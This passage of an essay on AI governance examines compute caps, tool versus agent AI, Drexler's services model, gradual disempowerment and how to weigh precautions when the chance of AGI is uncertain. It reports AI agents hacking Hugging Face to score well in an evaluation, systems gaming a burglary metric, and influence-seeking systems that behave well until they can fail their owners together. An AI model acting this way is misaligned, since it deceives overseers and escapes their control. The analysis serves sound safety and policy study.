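The proposed limits are 10<sup>27</sup> total arithmetic operations for training a system and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running it. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model needs between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second to process text as fast as a person, so the second limit is at least ten thousand times higher than that. He concedes that limits this high would not by themselves prevent a dangerous AGI, so he also proposes the safety cases and would make developers liable for harm even without proof of negligence.

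Governments could enforce the limits through the chips, which only a handful of companies can make. A chip could require a new licence after every small amount of work, so withholding the licence would switch the model off. The chip's response time to a signal could also show roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that responds within that time can't be more than 150 kilometres from the sender.

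These measures would need constant adjustment. If algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient every year, as in the image recognition study, after five years a developer could do with 10<sup>25</sup> operations what had once taken 10<sup>27</sup>. To keep capabilities where they were, the limit would have to fall about a hundredfold, to less than Aguirre's figure for training GPT-4. Aguirre accepts that limits on computation might eventually become irrelevant. The ban would also have to hold everywhere. If it had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting fifty years.

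In this world AGI is absent because people have kept it from being built, and they could fail to keep doing so. They would have to watch companies and governments as well as machines, and somebody would still need to know how to control an AGI in case one appeared. The absence of AGI would therefore be a bad reason to stop working on the strong form of the problem.

### The tools that would be left

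Aguirre would keep what he calls Tool AI: systems with narrow expertise, systems that answer questions but don't act, and combinations of these that people can monitor. He thinks they could provide almost everything people want from AGI, though more slowly. On whether people could manage such tools, he answers "a clear...maybe". Even without AGI, tools could help an amateur make weapons, impersonate people on a huge scale, replace many workers and manipulate people one at a time.

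It may also be hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. A model that gives excellent advice about what to do next becomes one once somebody writes a short program to carry out the advice and report the results to the model. Aguirre recognises this and counts a system as autonomous if people could easily make it so. By that standard, few of today's leading language models would qualify as passive tools.

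Magpie, the imaginary bank system that could only hack and trade, shows a different weakness. It is autonomous and highly intelligent but very narrow. It would need a safety case and audits before deployment, but its narrowness could excuse it from the strictest liability. Aguirre would probably reply as he does about an expert system in virology, which he would regulate more strictly because of what it could do, even if it were narrow and passive. This is sensible, but it means regulators would need a list of dangerous powers as well as a count of properties.

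### Limits that move

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think limits would be necessary even if every system had the right goals, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

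*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each one. All the leading companies would follow the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. This proposal would not keep AGI from arriving, because a company could build a machine that matched people at everything and still be below the first limit.

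Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains it as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave probability *p*<sub>1</sub> to the piece that actually came first, *p*<sub>2</sub> to the next, and so on for *N* pieces, then

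perplexity = (1/*p*<sub>1</sub> · 1/*p*<sub>2</sub> · … · 1/*p<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>1/*N*</sup>

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity can be measured without defining AGI, but it describes only a model's predictions and leaves out what people connect the model to. A model that answers recipe questions has the same perplexity as a thousand copies of it with access to a power grid. Perplexity also doesn't compare a model with people, although the proposed limits are relative to people. OpenAI's suggestion for the first threshold, whether people can still monitor what models do, relates much more directly to control.

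Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, and Downes is right if the company that wants to pass a threshold also judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. But a limit that moves can still restrain a company if somebody else decides when it moves.

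### General capability without a general agent

Aguirre's combined tools resemble an older idea from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Aguirre cites. Drexler argued that AI might come to do everything expected of AGI without anyone building a general agent. Companies would instead offer more and more services, each with a limited task, such as translating text, designing a part or checking someone else's design. One service would develop new services.

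Drexler's example is medical research. A single superintelligent agent, told to cure cancer, might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. But research already consists of many jobs, and different systems could do them. One could model cells, another plan experiments, and a third look for flaws in the plan. Others could explain the likely consequences to the doctors, patients and regulators who have to approve it. If the project needed an ability that no existing service had, a development service would build a system that had it.

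AI could improve itself in the same way, by taking over the tasks of AI research from people one at a time. Each task automated speeds up progress a little, so the next is automated sooner. This could eventually amount to an intelligence explosion, even though no system ever rewrites itself.

Drexler says that the "comprehensive" in his "comprehensive AI services" is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. Whether his world contains AGI therefore depends partly on whether the whole collection of services counts as one system. No single service matches people at every task, but the collection does, and one of its services gives users a single convenient way to reach all the others. So "AGI is never achieved" can mean that no *agent* is ever that general or that AI *as a whole* never is. Only in the second case would people still have work that machines can't do.

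Drexler thinks services would be easier to control. Developers can test a component that doesn't change after they release it. They can restrict its information, time and computing power, and have independent systems check one another. If each of three checkers misses 10% of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in a thousand will get past all three. If they all make the same mistakes, one in ten will get past them, the same as with a single checker.

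Drexler doesn't claim that AI services would be safe without a general agent. Bad actors could use them too, some would be addictive, and several harmless ones might combine into something that behaves like an agent with goals. A customer could also order a dangerous agent. He expects somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to.

### Does competition favour agents?

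The usual objection is that agents would drive tools out of the market. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that only advise people will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act and learn from the results. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its engineers intended.

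This is a serious problem for Aguirre, who wants many tools to stay passive. It affects Drexler less, because the AI services he describes include agents. He denied only that people would gain much from an agent that has open-ended goals and keeps changing itself.

The way companies build AI in 2026 supports each side on different points. Competition has clearly favoured agents, which already do part of OpenAI's research. But these agents mostly do assigned jobs, and development and use are still largely separate, as Drexler expected. AI is also speeding up AI research one task at a time, as he predicted.

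Drexler was less right about specialisation. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report, still agrees with much of it but says it neglected foundation models, which developers train once on a very broad range of data and then adapt to many uses. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and plan an experiment. This weakens Drexler's safeguards. As Carlsmith warned, developers can't easily limit what a component made from such a model knows. And if the designer, the critic and the monitor are all versions of one model, they are more likely to share its blind spots, so together they may catch few mistakes that one alone would miss.

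Drexler also expected that optimising a system for a limited task would keep it on that task, with "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to do well in an evaluation. A limited goal doesn't limit how a system pursues it unless the system's training or surroundings penalise unwanted methods.

A lack of demand for general agents is unlikely to prevent AGI. Companies already want agents, and they build them from general models.

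### Losing control by degrees

Some writers argue that people could lose control without any machine seizing it. If so, proving that no machine could defeat humanity would not rule out a loss of control. But each of these arguments depends on AI replacing people in some kind of work, and any that requires AI to replace them in nearly all work also requires something very like AGI.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the idea that societies serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People would keep their votes and property for a while, but would have less and less power to defend them. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if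 every AI system involved worked as intended.

A rough calculation shows how much work AI would have to take over. Suppose that machines do a share *a* of the work behind every product at almost no cost. An hour of human work then produces

1 / (1 − *a*)

times as much as before. If *a* is 90%, that is ten times as much. People still do part of the work on everything, so if they all refused, production would stop. But if people wanted only three times as many products as before, they would need 3 × 10% = 30% of the original hours. Most people could lose their bargaining power long before machines could do everything.

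However, they would lose it to other people, namely the remaining workers and whoever owned the machines. Humanity as a whole would stop being needed only if *a* were very close to 100%. Aguirre cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators that has a similar turning point, with wages rising as AI takes over more parts of people's jobs, then collapsing once it replaces people altogether.

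In its full form, then, gradual disempowerment requires AI as a whole to be about as broad as AGI, but Drexler's services would be enough without a single general agent. If AGI is impossible because some human work is beyond any machine, the people who do that work would keep some power, though there may be few of them. Armed force may be an exception, because rulers have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey them. Machines that could replace soldiers and police might free a ruler from that need even if they could do nothing else. That would be a disaster for nearly everyone, but a person would still control the machines.

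The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a different process in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at achieving what people can measure, so AI will get better at that faster than at achieving what they really want. Suppose a city rewards a system for reducing reported burglaries. With the same effort, the system could prevent ten burglaries or make reporting so tedious that a hundred victims give up. It will do the latter, which lowers the reported number more but prevents no burglaries.

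An AI could manipulate crime figures with no more breadth of ability than the boat that circled the lagoon, and police forces run entirely by people have done it too. Usually the problem is corrected because victims complain, journalists investigate and voters replace the mayor. Christiano worries that AI will also become better than people at managing these reactions, until human reasoning can't compete with systems that improve their persuasion by trial and error. The failure would become permanent only if AI could outdo auditors, reporters, courts and political opponents. That would require much of an AGI's understanding of people and institutions, though not the ability to replace plumbers or nurses.

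Christiano also described a more sudden ending. Training might favour systems that seek influence, because seeking influence often leads to good scores. Such systems could behave well for years, until a war or a natural disaster caused many of them to fail their owners at once. By then people would depend on them too much to recover. Systems that wait for an opportunity need the strategic awareness Carlsmith described, so this version is almost as demanding as the standard argument. A similar breakdown could have a much simpler cause. If hospitals, banks and power companies all used the same model, one fault in it could affect all of them on the same day.

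Kasirzadeh's argument requires the least from AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence takes over, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Narrow systems and the people who misuse them can cause all of these harms, so AI would have to replace hardly any human work.

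But the harms have to accumulate, and societies also repair damage. Let *D<sub>t</sub>* be the damage in year *t*, *h* the new damage each year and *r* the share that people repair. Then

*D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − *r*) · *D<sub>t</sub>* + *h*

and the damage levels off at *h*/*r*. If each year brings 2 units of new damage and people repair 20% of the total, it never rises above 10, provided that it starts below that. If they repair only 5%, it approaches 40. A steady supply of new harms therefore doesn't lead to collapse by itself. The argument is strongest where AI damages the means of repair, for example by making voters unable to agree on what has gone wrong, and it needs evidence that this is happening faster than people can respond.

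Its conclusion is also only partly about control. If a weakened society collapses after a cyberattack, people have lost control of their future, even though they may have been able to switch off every AI system involved. Müller's wide control problem, which is how to make sure that AI turns out well for people, includes this case, but Bostrom's control problem does not.

### Who would make the important decisions?

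Drexler answers all stories of gradual loss of control by arguing that competition gives people little reason to hand over the decisions that matter most. Missile defence and trading require faster decisions than a person can make, so whoever refuses to automate them will lose. Strategy allows more time, so a system that can make an excellent decision can instead offer several excellent options and let a person choose. Even a quick choice among them would probably be a good one. Drexler therefore expects leaders to keep their authority, if only because they want to keep it.

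This is a good reason to doubt that governments will formally put machines in charge, but it gives less reason to think that leaders would really be in charge. Aguirre asks readers to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster. While the chief executive spends a day thinking about a decision, the staff do a hundred days' work, and their many small choices may settle the matter first. The adviser also chooses which options leaders see. If leaders can't tell a good list of options from a bad one, they are like the chess player who can only play the program's moves.

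How much this matters depends on whether leaders can still do without a particular AI system. A government that can compare advice from rival companies' systems, ask its own experts and run essential services by hand for a month keeps a good deal of control, even if it usually accepts the first recommendation. It could lose each of these abilities separately, even if AI stays well short of AGI, because each ability costs money to maintain every year and seems unnecessary until something goes wrong.

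## How to prepare when nobody knows whether AGI will be achieved

People have to choose precautions before they know whether anyone will build AGI. The probability that someone will, P(G) in the first section's equation, affects how much precaution is worth taking. It also affects which precautions are best, because if nobody builds AGI, some would still be useful and others would do harm.

### Three invented measures

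Suppose a government is considering three measures. Each costs 1 unit and, if AGI comes, saves 100 units on average, including cases in which AGI would have turned out well anyway. Without AGI, the "single-purpose" measure saves nothing, the "dual-purpose" measure saves 0.6 units, and the "drastic" measure does 5 units of harm.

If a measure costs *c* and saves *B* with AGI and *b* without it, and *p* is the probability of AGI, the measure is worthwhile when

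*p* · *B* + (1 − *p*) · *b* > *c*

which is the same as *p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*B* − *b*).

| Measure | Saves with AGI | Saves without AGI | Worthwhile if P(G) is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Dual-purpose | 100 | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| Drastic | 100 | −5 | 5.7% |

A measure that saves more than 1 unit without AGI would pay for itself whatever the probability of AGI.

Someone who is 95% sure that Landgrebe and Smith have proved AGI impossible, and who would otherwise give it an even chance, should put P(G) at 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. This is low enough to reject the drastic measure but high enough to adopt the other two, so being fairly confident that AGI is impossible is a poor reason to do nothing.

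As described, the drastic measure is never the best of the three. But people propose drastic measures because they expect them to work better, so suppose this one saves 150 units if AGI comes. If the government can afford only one measure, the drastic one is now better than the dual-purpose one when P(G) is above about 10%, and worse below that. Someone whose estimate of P(G) falls from 50% to 5% should switch measures, not just do less of the same one.

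### Measures that help either way

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They call three of their four groups of resilience policies "no regret" because they expect these policies to help whatever happens with AI. Examples include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, funding research on AI risks, building early warning systems and requiring companies to report incidents.

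The fourth group contains policies such as encouraging competition and releasing models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course. In the example, suppose an open release costs 1 unit, saves 3 without AGI and does 20 units of harm with it. It is then worthwhile only if P(G) is *below* about 8.7%.

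Their opponents accept much of the no-regret list. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, published a reply in 2025 called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It supports transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". The two sides disagree about whether such measures would be enough. The reply compares ordinary cybersecurity with counter-espionage. A good password keeps out a petty criminal, but an intelligence agency also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. If the AI systems defending a country were misaligned too, they might make a deal with the attacker's systems.

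Resilience also has a practical weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Protecting them would require legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government has a poor record of providing these. A fair comparison would therefore weigh drastic measures against the resilience that governments are likely to pay for.

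### Preparing for something that may never come

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report, gives two replies to people who want to wait. He says that those who call AGI impossible often confuse it with things like consciousness or humanlike thinking, whereas safety depends on what a system can do and what its goals are. He adds that skill at AI research alone could make a system dangerous, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies and make progress much faster.

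Bengio tells people who think AGI is possible but decades away that nobody can be sure of this, and that laws, regulators and treaties can take years or even decades to put in place. Suppose a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year. The chance that AGI arrives before the treaty is then 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 26%.

Bengio concludes that people should have very strong evidence before deciding that there is nothing to worry about. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait, which is reasonable for measures that would merely be wasted if AGI never comes. It is less convincing for measures that would then do harm, because their supporters also need evidence. Bengio partly accepts this, since he says any rational decision has to weigh drawbacks against benefits. He would accept a delay in curing cancer to gain time to make AI safe.

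Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also start from how long it takes to build institutions, but draw a different conclusion. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and build the ability to regulate well later, by recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and creating flexible legal powers. They think this would barely affect innovation, so the main cost would be public money. In their view, even a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would be justified many times over.

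They concede that their policies would be mostly redundant if progress levelled off, so the policies are close to the single-purpose measure. However, they are preparing for "transformative" AI, which they define as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Drexler's collection of specialised services might do that without any single system being an AGI, so the preparations could be useful even if AGI never arrived.

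Their calculation leaves out the chance that the preparations do harm. A flexible legal power created for an emergency remains even if the emergency never comes, and a later government could use it to favour certain companies or suppress research. If that is likely enough, the policy is more like the drastic measure. Governments could reduce this risk by spending on expertise and testing first, and by making any new powers expire unless legislators renew them.

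### Measures that could do harm

Most of the dispute is about "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it or banning the open release of models. If superintelligence is coming, such limits would let governments watch the few companies able to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits would make matters much worse if AI is a normal technology. They expect that a few companies would gain more market power, many products would share one model's flaws, and fewer outside researchers would be able to study the most advanced systems.

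Even lawyers sympathetic to legal restrictions on AI recognise that they have drawbacks. In *Governing AI R&D*, which sets out a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI in the United States, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that making AI research secret by law would be a classic "prior restraint", where a government blocks speech before it happens. US courts rarely allow this.

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification. It acts on harms that people expect but have not seen, it restricts people other than those who cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. They point out that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. But the main techniques for building AI are already public, and they expect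 rivals to match the best models within months. Delaying rivals by each further month would require stricter controls.

A delay of a few months might still be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their argument is mostly about misuse, where the danger grows as more people get access. A loss of control, however, could begin inside the first company to build a sufficiently capable system, so rules for the leading companies could reduce that risk even if they did nothing about misuse. But if other companies caught up within months, the rules would soon have to cover them too.

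Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation in the invented example. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for AGI, so estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how large the costs and benefits of policies would be either, or even whether some policies would do more good than harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

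Being very uncertain about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it were absent. In its reply, the AI Futures Project argues that people have to make decisions about nuclear war with equally poor numbers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. The Project also notes that in early March 2020, some people considered a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about because predictions of one relied on unproven assumptions.

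The thresholds in the example require only a judgement about whether P(G) is above or below a certain figure, not a precise probability. However, people who cannot agree whether P(G) is 1% or 90% will not agree on a drastic measure, though they could agree on a dual-purpose one. This is a good reason to start with resilience, whether or not AGI is likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to reduce the uncertainty, for example by monitoring how people use AI and funding joint studies by researchers who disagree. In the example, if P(G) is 5%, the original drastic measure loses 0.75 units on average, so the government should reject it. If research could establish for certain whether AGI was coming, the government could adopt the measure only when it was needed, and would gain 0.05 × 99, or 4.95 units on average. The research would therefore be worth up to 4.95 units, but only if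 it gave an answer early enough for the measure to work. Bengio's point about slow institutions is thus a reason to start the research soon.

### Does AGI distract from present harms?

Critics often say that attention to AGI takes effort away from addressing harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, argues that funding and policy attention go to governance mechanisms that nobody can design before the feared system exists. In the invented example, if the single-purpose measure costs 1 unit of money and also displaces work worth 3 units, it becomes worthwhile only when P(G) is above 4% rather than 1%.

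Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews. It says that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

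A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows logically, so Swoboda and colleagues examine whether the premises are true.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument that concern about existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Investment in generative AI rose sharply as worry about existential risk grew, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Executives in many industries have influence, and they usually use it to play risks down. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, because some work on present harms, such as removing biased material from training data, may do little about existential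 risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, but readers can check their examples.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individuals. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they considered more likely than catastrophe throughout. One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction, as people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a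 ten-point scale. However, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

People in a survey can worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on institutions as an open question. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, provide some evidence from reports by AI committees in 18 US states. None of the reports discussed the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, while 61% discussed unfair discrimination and 44% discussed false information. Only one mentioned the loss of human agency. Fear of AGI cannot explain that neglect, since the reports barely discussed AGI. Industry influence is a more plausible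 explanation, as 19 of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report came from industry and three represented civic groups.

Existential risk doesn't seem to dominate the news either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage, found it in 6.7% of its North American articles and risks to society in 50.9%. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for winning public support in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the most effective. Campaigners worried about AGI therefore have a reason to talk about present harms.

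Money and researchers' time are harder to assess. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) say that the AI safety and AI ethics communities compete for attention and funding. They used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that 95.4% did not engage with the tensions between them. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side. This shows that the fields mostly work separately. None of these studies measured whether grants for AGI research would otherwise have paid for research on bias, so the claim about funding remains untested.

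Bengio objects to asking people to stop discussing one danger for the sake of another, and notes that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet so that child labour gets more attention. He thinks the people concerned about each danger should be allies, because they all want public oversight of AI. He says he would understand the complaint if there were a strong argument that catastrophic AI risks are impossible. The argument that one danger distracts from another does get stronger as the probability of AGI falls, because preparing for AGI becomes less likely to help, while the work it displaces is lost either way.

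### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

Some people object that worry about AGI works like a confidence trick. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You put the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>), so the stranger raises the promised reward until even that chance of it is worth more than the wallet. If you always choose the option with the highest expected value, you have to hand over the wallet. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

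The same thing can happen with AGI if the stakes are large enough. Some people count extinction as unimaginably bad because it would prevent all future lives. If the drastic measure saves 10<sup>15</sup> units with AGI instead of 100, the threshold for choosing it falls from 5.7% to about six in a quadrillion. The 5 units of harm it does without AGI then hardly affect the decision, and almost no evidence that AGI is unlikely would change it.

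One reply is to limit how much any outcome can count. If avoiding the worst possible outcome is worth at most 1,000 units, a single-purpose measure that costs 1 unit is not worthwhile when P(G) is below 0.1%. Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some very small level, such as one in a million. Both replies justify refusing the mugger, but critics call the probability cut-off arbitrary, because an outcome just below it is ignored even though a slightly more likely one can count for a great deal.

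Winter and Bullock's reply applies more directly to drastic measures. Advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could cause a catastrophe as well as prevent one. When the stakes are enormous either way, multiplying by a huge number doesn't show which way to act, and people still have to judge which possibility is more likely.

Bengio answers that the probabilities aren't tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that many outcomes would be bad enough to justify precautions even if the losses were finite. But individual estimates vary enormously. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero.

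By late 2026, some forecasts gave AGI a very high probability. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group expects faster progress than many others do, but even a tenth of its lowest figure would be 3.5%. At such probabilities, spending 1 unit to save 100 is ordinary insurance, and the comparison with Pascal's mugging fails. The comparison still applies to anyone who thinks AGI is practically impossible and supports drastic measures only because the stakes are so high.

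The probability can also be small at a later step, because a single project is unlikely to be what prevents a loss of control. With the earlier illustrative figures of 0.5 for P(G) and 0.2 for the chance of losing control if AGI comes, a project that would prevent one in a thousand of those losses has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing one. That is roughly an American's annual chance of dying on the road, which most people consider high enough to justify wearing a seat belt.
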